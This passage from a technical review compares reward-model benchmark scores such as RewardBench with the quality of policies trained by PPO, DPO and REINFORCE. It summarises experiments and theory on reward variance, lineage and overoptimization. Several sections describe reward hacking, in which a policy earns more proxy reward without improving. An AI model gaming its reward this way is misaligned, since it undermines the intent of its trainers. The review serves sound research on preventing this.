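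| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, six sources | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, six sources | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

At 13B, the wider mixture raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points and the best-of-16 average by 1.4, but the average after PPO fell from 62.2 to 61.6. At 70B, the wider mixture barely changed the RewardBench score, and the average after PPO fell by one point. Of the four reward models, the one with by far the lowest RewardBench score, 61.0, produced the second-best policy.

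A drop of 0.6 points between two PPO runs is weak evidence by itself, but the team repeated all four runs after replacing many of the UltraFeedback prompts with math and coding questions. In each cell below, the first number is for the UltraFeedback reward model and the second is for the six-source one.

| Reward model size and PPO prompts | Average | GSM8K | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback prompts | 62.2 / 61.6 | 53.0 / 51.0 | 47.7 / 46.8 |
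| 13B, remixed prompts | 61.9 / 60.9 | 54.5 / 50.5 | 47.8 / 43.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback prompts | 62.8 / 61.8 | 58.0 / 51.5 | 47.3 / 46.1 |
| 70B, remixed prompts | 62.4 / 61.1 | 56.5 / 52.0 | 48.4 / 44.9 |

The UltraFeedback reward model did better in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same four reward models, but they make it unlikely that the wider mixture has a real benefit obscured by noise. The math results especially give reason to doubt that adding a source for a skill will improve that skill. Ivison and colleagues included PRM800K specifically for math, but the policies scored 2 to 6.5 points lower on GSM8K with the mixture that contained it.

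The averages also hide some opposing changes in individual skills. With the 70B reward models and UltraFeedback prompts, the wider mixture raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.7 to 31.6 but lowered its GSM8K score from 58.0 to 51.5. A developer building a chat assistant might well accept that tradeoff.

The mixture probably failed to help partly because its other sources were worse than UltraFeedback. When the team trained policies with DPO on one dataset at a time, the UltraFeedback policy averaged 61.0 and the other five averaged between 56.9 and 59.2. Adding those five datasets broadened the reward model's training data, which helps on RewardBench, but reduced UltraFeedback's share. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange data harmed the 70B model's judgement of code in particular.

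A better reward model helped in one narrower setting. When the PPO prompts came from GSM8K's training set, the best policy trained with a 70B reward model reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before PPO. The 13B UltraFeedback model, by contrast, did worse on math when the prompts came from outside UltraFeedback.

Prompts could also matter far more than the reward model. With a Llama 3 8B policy, moving from an 8B to a 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. Keeping the 70B reward model but switching to the remixed prompts lowered the average to 58.9, mostly because the reasoning score fell sharply.

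### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues followed with a larger test in 2025. They used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy from their best-of-N experiment, with each of 17 reward models. The training prompts came from the Tulu preference mix. They tested each policy on nine tasks and reported the results of its best checkpoint across a range of training settings.

The starting policy averaged 54.1. Training it on the Tulu preference data with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, raised the average to 60.3. The DPO score is a useful baseline because a separate reward model adds work without benefit if it can't help a policy beat that score.

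The table groups the 17 reward models by base model and data. The Tulu base models are the SFT checkpoint and a later checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Base model and data | Reward models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, pooled mixes | 3 | 81.6–85.9 | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu mix | 6 | 76.2–78.8 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
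| Tulu, Skywork mix | 2 | 87.1–88.3 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu or pooled | 3 | 88.6–89.3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu, reversed labels | 3 | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Only two of the 17 policies beat the DPO version, and the better of them did so by 0.4 points.

Five of the reward models allow a comparison of mixtures, since they share the Tulu 8B SFT base and a learning rate.

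| Training data | Epochs | RewardBench | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 1 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, second run | 1 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 1 | 87.1 | 58.5 |
| Skywork | 2 | 88.3 | 57.0 |
| Both | 1 | 85.9 | 60.4 |

Replacing the Tulu mix with the Skywork mix raises the RewardBench score by more than 8 points, but the resulting policy scores 1.0 to 1.8 points lower after one epoch of reward model training and 2.5 to 3.3 points lower after two. The one-epoch gap is only a little larger than the noise, since two Tulu runs with the same settings differ by 0.8 points. However, the second epoch on Skywork data again raised the RewardBench score, by 1.2 points, and lowered the policy's score by 1.5.

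Pooling the mixes keeps most of Skywork's RewardBench gain without the drop in policy performance. The pooled reward model scores 7 points higher than the Tulu reward models, but its policy only matches the second Tulu run, to within 0.1 points.

This comparison is seriously confounded because PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix. The reward models trained on Tulu data had already seen those prompts with ranked responses, while the Skywork models had not. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch. The reward models trained on Skywork data may therefore have learned good preferences that transfer poorly to unfamiliar prompts. Running PPO on Skywork prompts, or on prompts from neither mix, would help show whether the drop comes from the prompt mismatch or from worse preference data.

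The mismatch in PPO prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same Skywork models also trailed in best-of-N, where the prompts came from the test tasks.

### A floor, a plateau and a second lineage

Whether RewardBench appears to predict PPO results depends almost entirely on which of the 17 models one includes. The published scores give these Pearson correlations between a reward model's RewardBench score and its policy's average:

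| Reward models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.81 |
| All except the worst control | 16 | 0.14 |
| All except the three reversed-label controls | 14 | −0.81 |
| Same lineage as the policy, trained on Tulu data or the pool | 9 | −0.10 |

Most of the positive correlation comes from one reward model. It ranks 21.9% of RewardBench pairs correctly, far below chance, so PPO trained the policy to write mostly worse responses, and the policy's average fell from 54.1 to 38.0. The next control is close to chance, at 54.2%, and barely changed the policy's average. The third ranks 67.9% correctly and improved the policy by 2.3 points.

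RewardBench can therefore identify a reward model too poor to use, but candidates in a tuning loop rarely score anywhere near that low.

Policy performance plateaus above that level. The nine matched reward models range from 76.2 to 85.9 on RewardBench and from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, yet the nine policies trained on their rewards all average between 59.5 and 60.7. This 1.2-point spread is not much wider than the 0.8-point gap between the two identical Tulu runs. The best of all 17 policies came from the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, excluding the controls.

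No other benchmark predicts the PPO results better for these nine models. The other benchmarks' correlations with those results run from −0.44 for PPE Correctness to 0.12 for PPE's human votes, and the correlation for best-of-N results is −0.11. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The data show no sign of a modest relationship but can't rule one out.

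Reporting results from the best checkpoint may make the plateau look flatter than it is. A weaker reward model could improve the policy for a while and then begin to damage it, and the best checkpoint would not show the damage. A developer who picks checkpoints the same way would also avoid that damage, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps might see larger differences between reward models.

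The strong negative correlation among 14 models comes from comparing two groups. The five unmatched reward models have the highest RewardBench scores, from 87.1 to 89.3, but produced the lowest-scoring policies, from 54.5 to 58.5. A developer who chose the top scorer, a Llama-based model at 89.3, would have ended up with a policy that scored 56.4, the same as one of the reversed-label controls.

Policies trained with the Llama-based reward models show the largest drop in score, and the prompts don't explain it, because all three had Tulu data in their training. With the Tulu mix, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct yields a policy that scores 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for those built on Tulu 8B SFT with the same learning rate and number of epochs. With the pooled data, the two Llama-based models yield policies that score 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4. The gap remained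 when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty.

Of the 17 reward models, the three Llama-based ones also did best at best-of-N sampling from the same starting policy, so they could select its good responses. Lineage evidently has an effect that appears only once the policy starts to change.

It is less clear how closely a reward model must be related to the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share the Llama 3.1 8B base and differ only in post-training. That difference was enough to lower scores by 3 to 6 points, whereas reward models built on the later Tulu checkpoint worked about as well as those built on the policy's own SFT checkpoint. The experiments covered three Llama-based reward models and one policy. They excluded models with a different tokenizer, such as Qwen, because these are harder to combine with the policy in PPO.

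Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 for PPO, which is consistent with this because label noise spread their reward models over much of the slope between the floor and the plateau.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained models instead of using test suites. In September 2024 they chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They say they stopped at nine because of cost. Training a language model against a reward model or an automatic judge can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

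The experiment used 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena users and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. The starting policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and every reward model scored the same 128,000 responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn rank was the same for all nine reward models. DPO on each reward model's 8,000 pairs then produced one policy per reward model. Apart from chance, the nine policies therefore differ only because the reward models ranked the responses differently.

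The team put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, with three unmodified Llama models as baselines. Users cast 12,190 votes, each between two anonymous responses. The RewardBench column below covers the six reward models from the earlier PPE comparison.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | – | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | – | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
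| InternLM2 7B | – | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.4 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.2 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The three reward models with the highest RewardBench scores in the table left the policy no better than before training. OffsetBias, which had the lowest of the six scores, improved it by 22 Arena points. On the Arena scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the 44-point gap between the best and worst of the nine policies means that users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The differences are small, but several are well outside the intervals.

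Frick and colleagues report that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The correlation is −0.69 across the six reward models with scores in the table. The Skywork 27B model may have been set up incorrectly in this study, as its poor PPE result suggested, but excluding it leaves the correlation unchanged. With so few models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that higher RewardBench scores do harm. But it makes it hard to argue that a few more points at the top of RewardBench lead to a better policy.

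Adjusting the votes for length and formatting changes the results little. Policies trained on rewards from the three reward models with the highest RewardBench scores still score 1170 or 1171, compared with 1177 for the starting policy.

The team split its benchmark of human votes into six categories, including math, coding and instruction following, and put the scores on a common scale. A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted its policy's Arena score better than its average across categories did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. If reward models were scored by their weaker categories, a large gain in one category would not offset a loss in another, as it can in an unweighted average.

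Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is weak. This explanation fits PPO better than it fits their own experiment, which used DPO. DPO trained on a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, so the policy could not search for responses that the reward model overrates. They also compared many metrics and categories on only nine policies, and the highest of many correlations will look high partly by chance.

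Using DPO also limits the study. Each reward model only had to rank responses the policy had already written, and gave no feedback as the policy changed. This task is closer to best-of-N than to PPO, so it is more surprising that higher RewardBench scores brought no benefit.

### Experiments in which better scores came with better policies

The reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. NVIDIA built it from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then used it to train that same Llama model as the policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard, which uses a language model to judge responses to difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 79.

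| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| After DPO (scaled version) | 52.9 | 41.0 | 8.74 | 1,515 |
| After PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
| After REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |

The gain is impressive, but it depended heavily on the training algorithm. With the same reward model and prompts, the policy trained with REINFORCE scored 26 points higher on Arena Hard than the one trained with PPO. REINFORCE is older and simpler. In the team's version, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the update for each response depends on how far its reward exceeds the average of the other three. PPO trains an additional network to predict the reward, and the team suspects that errors in those predictions held the policy back.

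REINFORCE also reached higher rewards than PPO, so in this case the policy that scored higher with the reward model also did better on independent tests, as one would hope from a good reward model. Responses grew by 27%, so some of the improvement on Arena Hard may reflect the judge's bias toward longer responses. But AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, and its score still rose by almost 20 points.

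Malik and colleagues' results suggest that the conditions were also favourable, because the reward model and the policy shared a lineage and the reinforcement learning prompts came from the reward model's training data. The two runs show that a reward model scoring 94.1 on RewardBench can produce an excellent policy, but because both used the same reward model, they can't show whether one scoring 90 would have done worse.

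In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared four reward models by using each one to train two policies with reinforcement learning, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Qwen 2.5 7B. They averaged each policy's scores on MT-Bench, two versions of Arena Hard, and WildBench, which consists of difficult requests from real users.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
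|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | – | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 Gemma 2 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Comparing the two 8B reward models gives the strongest evidence in these experiments that better preference data for a reward model can improve a policy. Both start from the same Llama model and differ mainly in their training data. Replacing the 2024 mixture with the 26 million curated pairs raised the Llama policy's average by 9.3 points and the Qwen policy's by 6.4. With the new reward model, both policies slightly outperformed the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

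This comparison is weaker evidence for tuning against RewardBench. The V2 Qwen3 4B model scores 0.9 points lower on RewardBench than the 2024 Gemma model, which is several times its size, yet it produces better policies in both cases. The seven-benchmark average ranks all four reward models in the same order as their policies. RewardBench 2 does too, though it separates the Qwen3 4B and Gemma models by only 0.2 points. A random ordering of four models would match the policy order one time in 24, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

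These results also complicate the findings on lineage. The 2024 Llama reward model made the Llama policy worse than it had been before reinforcement learning but improved the Qwen policy by almost 6 points. The four reward models rank in the same order for both policies, which wouldn't happen if shared lineage determined the outcome. Liu and colleagues used a different training recipe from Malik and colleagues, and it may be less sensitive to lineage.

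Two features of the experiment favour the newer reward models. First, the team drew its reinforcement learning prompts from its own preference data pool, which also supplied training data for the V2 models. This is the same confound as with the Tulu prompts, except that here it favours the higher-scoring models. Second, all the tests use language models to judge open-ended responses, whereas most of the tests in the two PPO studies have checkable answers. A reward model that learned to favour responses these judges rate highly could raise the scores without making the policy more accurate.

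For math, *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between scores on its own benchmark, Libra Bench, and the results of reinforcement learning. Libra Bench has about 3,700 responses by five reasoning models to 204 hard problems from MATH and the AIME competitions. Half of the responses are wrong. The reward model sees one response at a time, without a reference solution, and has to decide whether the answer is correct. Among existing models, those that reason at length before judging got 74 to 79% right, and the others got 55 to 69%.

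Libra Bench matches its intended use much more closely than RewardBench matches general chat training. Its wrong responses are mistakes that reasoning models made on their own, and it tests the judgement that the policy's training requires, which is whether each answer is right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues also compared reward models over a wide range of accuracy, starting barely above chance, so the correlation they report may partly reflect the same rise between floor and plateau as in the RewardBench 2 runs.

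## Why ranking accuracy can rise without improving the policy

Ranking accuracy measures how often a reward model puts test responses in the right order. What a policy learns also depends on who wrote the responses, how far apart their scores are, and which reward model errors the policy encounters. A new data mixture can raise accuracy while leaving these factors unchanged or making them worse.

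### Test responses from other models

Most responses in RewardBench 2 come from a pool of 20 language models. In PPO, the reward model scores responses from a single model, the policy, whose style shifts during training. A training data source can therefore make a reward model more accurate on the benchmark's mixed pool without making it more accurate on the policy's responses.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models that differ in this respect. The policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. All five reward models learned from UltraFeedback prompts. For some prompts, the team replaced UltraFeedback's responses, which other models had written, with pairs sampled from the policy. ArmoRM labelled every pair and stood in for the true reward.

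| On-policy share of training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| 25% | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| 75% | 73.2 | 65.6 |
| 100% | 63.0 | 66.0 |

A developer who chose by accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the mixture with no on-policy pairs, which produces the reward model that is least accurate on the policy's own responses. Compared with that mixture, the half-and-half mixture scores only 0.4 points lower on UltraFeedback and 5.3 points higher on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's responses worked poorly for training the policy. These models also tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward without getting better.

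According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), even unlimited data of the same kind doesn't remove the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best compromise for the responses in its data. Once the policy changes, a different compromise would fit its new responses better.

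Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, giving each preference pair the weight

w = [ π(y_c|x) π(y_r|x) ] / [ π_0(y_c|x) π_0(y_r|x) ],

where π is the current policy and π_0 is the starting policy, which wrote the pairs. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this produced better policies than standard PPO or DPO without any new labels. The formula needs the probability that each response had under the model that wrote it, so it would be hard to apply to a public mixture with dozens of authors. But it sets weights by what the policy now writes, which a benchmark score can't do.

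Reward models are also biased towards text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to each of 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than those built on Llama or Qwen did, and the same held for the other two families. Because every reward model ranked the same responses, differences in quality can't explain the pattern. The bias is small but statistically significant.

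Training data has a similar effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu mix, which includes responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork mix did. Adding a data source may therefore also make a reward model favor responses from the models that generated that data.

Such a stylistic preference can change a reward model's benchmark score when the correct and incorrect responses have different authors. It mostly cancels out when one model wrote all four responses, as in RewardBench 2's precise instruction following category. It should also cancel out in best-of-N, where every candidate comes from the same policy. PPO, however, can move the policy towards the favoured style. This might help explain why Llama-based reward models selected well among a Tulu policy's responses but trained that policy badly, though Malik and colleagues did not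 test the connection.

Wen and colleagues' results seem to count against all this. Testing on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve their predictions. It did slightly better for PPO and slightly worse for best-of-N than test sets written by three other models, and most of the differences could be noise.

But their reward models differed only in how many training labels the team had flipped at random. Random flips should damage a reward model's judgement of responses from every source about equally, so the source of the test responses would hardly matter. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses, which is closer to what happens when a developer reweights sources. The two findings are compatible if off-policy testing misleads mainly when the candidate reward models were trained on responses from different sources.

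Benchmark accuracy is also a less reliable guide to policy improvement when the benchmark's prompts differ from those used to train the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained policies on UltraFeedback prompts with 13 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than their accuracy on examples with the same UltraFeedback prompts.

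Reward estimates can also be too high on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a language model to estimate the probability that a math solution is correct, after adjusting it on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. A small Qwen policy trained on these estimates scored 76.8% on a 500-problem MATH test, about the same as one trained with the answer key. When they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the estimates averaged 0.28, although 17% of the solutions were correct. That policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Training a reward model on easy math pairs could produce the same kind of overconfidence, and a test on easy problems wouldn't reveal it.

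### Equal rankings with unequal gaps

Two reward models can rank every response identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. Razin and colleagues explain this with reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the responses that a policy is likely to write. For a policy π and a prompt x, it is

Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄ )² ] = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ],

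where y and y′ are independent responses from π and r̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. The second form is half the average squared gap between two of the policy's responses. Ranking accuracy uses only the sign of each gap.

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt, of which A is the best and C the worst.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
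| Policy's probability | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Reward model 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.29 | 0.226 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.91 | 0.039 |

Both reward models rank all three pairs correctly, and both would make the same choice in best-of-N. Now let the policy learn by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and REINFORCE. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. An update changes the logit of response y in proportion to

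π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ ).

For response A, this is 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.213 with the first reward model and 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.027 with the second. After one update of size 1, the probability of A rises from 30% to 39% with the first model and to 31% with the second.

Both models' scores already run from −1 to 1, so multiplying the second model's scores would not make it equivalent to the first. Nearly all of the second model's range separates C, which the policy almost never writes, from the other two. Scaling rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², but it also amplifies the noise in a gradient estimated from samples. Razin and colleagues tried scaling in preliminary experiments, and the trends didn't change. In their main experiments, they put all reward models on a common scale.

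Their central theorem covers ordinary language models as well as this toy policy. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

( average reward variance )^(−1/3),

with the variance taken over the training prompts at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof starts from an earlier result that a small variance implies a small gradient. A small gradient might still grow quickly once training begins, so the team shows that the higher derivatives are small too. The policy is then on a nearly flat part of the objective and can't leave it quickly.

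For policies with one logit per response, the theorem implies that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly if the model scores one good response far above everything else. The proof constructs extreme cases, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are usually slow. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

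An answer key can cause the same problem in practice. It makes no ranking errors, but if the policy fails a hard problem in all eight attempts, every attempt earns zero. As Agnihotri and Kapoor point out, the rewards in that group then have zero variance, so the policy learns nothing from it.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the Pythia policy with each of the five reward models and with a sixth, made by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They used RLOO, a form of REINFORCE. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had these Pearson correlations with the properties of the six reward models:

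| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The squeezed model, with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. Even ArmoRM's original scores, with a variance of 0.256, did worse than one of the trained reward models for the first couple of passes. In longer runs, the trained models' inaccuracy made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

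With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and 0.83 is barely above that. The negative correlations for accuracy are due in large part to the artificial sixth model. Among the five trained models, variance rises from 0.314 to 0.630 as accuracy on the policy's responses rises from 58.7% to 66.0%. The experiment therefore shows that low variance can limit a policy's improvement even when the reward is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't show that variance matters more than on-policy accuracy among reward models that developers would train.

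In a further experiment, the team trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that most improved the true reward varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward. Those gains did not carry over to the true reward because the model ranked too many responses wrongly.

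A flat objective delays learning at the start of training, but at the end it seems to keep the policy where the reward model can still be trusted. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect the flatness of the region where training ends with the reward model's accuracy there. Steering the policy towards flatter regions raised its win rate with a GPT judge.

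The theory suggests that combining data sources that disagree can slow the policy's learning without lowering ranking accuracy. If a new source lowers the share of pairs favouring the fuller answer from 77% to 55%, ranking accuracy stays the same, but the reward gap in that answer's favour under the Bradley–Terry loss shrinks from 1.2 to 0.2. The variance depends on the square of this gap, which falls by a factor of 36. If the other kinds of comparison keep their gaps, the policy will learn this preference much more slowly, even though no category score has changed. Razin and colleagues didn't test this case.

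### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues instead sort errors by their effect on the policy gradient, using the same update rule, π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ ).

| Response with the wrong reward | Reward it gets | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Any except the best | Below the policy's average | Usually harmless, since the response loses probability anyway |
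| One the starting policy almost never writes | Any | Negligible, unless training is long |
| Mediocre, but likelier than the best | Too low | Can help the policy reach the best response |
| Bad | Higher than the best response | Reward hacking |
| Bad, but likelier than the best | Above average, below the best | Can stall the policy |

The second row holds because the update for a response is proportional to its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on responses below a certain probability barely change the trained policy, even when the gradient takes every possible response into account. That threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run can matter in a long one.

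That an error can help is more surprising. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Say that the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01 for the best response, 0.20 for the mediocre one and 0.79 for the bad ones. Its average reward is −0.62, so the updates are

best: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016,

mediocre: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284.

The mediocre response gets an update more than 17 times as large only because it is more likely. The policy soon produces almost nothing else, and the probability of the best response falls. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so further updates are small and improvement is slow. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

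Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. Its ranking accuracy is lower because it no longer separates the mediocre response from the bad ones. The average reward becomes −0.98, the best response gets an update of 0.020, and every other update is negative, so training shifts probability directly to the best response.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how long training lasts. With the probabilities above, the true reward at first rises more than 40 times faster under the accurate reward, because moving from −1 to 0.8 is most of the possible gain. The error helps only if the accurate reward would have left the policy stuck at 0.8. The similarity of the responses also matters, because learning the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one if the two are alike.

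Something like this happened when Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared a partial reward, which gave 0.5 for each constraint met, with a strict reward, which gave 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, the partial reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the strict reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. The team also found cases where the partial reward succeeded and the strict one failed, so the size of the starting gap doesn't by itself determine which reward will work.

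The proofs assume a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. The single-prompt assumption matters most for data mixtures, because training on one kind of prompt also changes a policy's responses to others.

In one set of experiments with 13 reward models and four small policies, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. A version of accuracy that excludes some harmless errors usually predicted the gain slightly better. Giving more weight to test items whose responses the policy was more likely to produce did not consistently improve the prediction. This suggests that errors on improbable responses are not the main reason accuracy predicts the gain poorly, at least for these models and prompts.

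A new data source can raise a category score by correcting the reward model's errors on responses the policy would never produce. Skywork's gain in Focus may be an example, if the policy rarely goes off topic. A smaller gain in detecting mistakes the policy does make, such as plausible but false facts, could improve the policy more.

### How optimization amplifies errors

Even a rare reward model error can matter, because policies learn to write whatever earns a high reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarizes the typical result, in which the reward from a fixed proxy almost always keeps rising as the policy optimizes it, while the true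 reward rises for a while and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce this overoptimization but don't eliminate it.

Wen and colleagues asked how much of it ranking accuracy should predict. They start with the mildest kind of error, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise:

r = r\* + z.

Both terms follow normal distributions with mean zero, with variance σ_r² for r\* and σ² for z. Among responses with proxy reward c, some have a high score because they are good and others because their noise happens to be positive. Their average true reward is

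E[ r\* | r = c ] = d · c, with d = σ_r² / ( σ_r² + σ² ).

So d is the share of the policy's proxy reward that is true reward. If the noise is as large as the differences in quality, d is 0.5, and a policy that averages 2 points of proxy reward averages 1 point of true reward.

The same two variances determine ranking accuracy, which is the probability that noise doesn't reverse the order of two random responses. Wen and colleagues leave it as an integral and solve it numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives

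accuracy = 1 − arccos( √d ) / π.

| Ranking accuracy | Share of the reward that is real (d) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% |

On these assumptions, raising ranking accuracy from 70% to 75% adds 15 points to the share of the reward that is real, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds only 7. That would fit a plateau among good reward models. However, the formula applies to random pairs of the policy's own responses, which are much harder to rank than RewardBench's pairs. The five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained ranked only 59 to 66% of such pairs correctly, which would make 7 to 23% of the reward real.

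In this model, the true reward always rises with the proxy reward, only more slowly, so the model can't explain why the true reward sometimes falls. The true reward can fall only if the errors are larger or more frequent among the responses that the proxy scores highest.

Wen and colleagues found signs of such errors when they compared the formula with their best-of-N results. Several reward models were far from the predicted curve. When the true reward was the model trained on unflipped labels, optimizing for the proxies caused almost no decline in it. When the true reward was the model trained on 15% flipped labels, it fell for nearly every proxy. Pairs of true and proxy rewards with similar accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how much overoptimization they showed. This happened even though best-of-N moves a policy only a limited distance. Its KL divergence from the original policy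 is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6.2 at N = 1,280.

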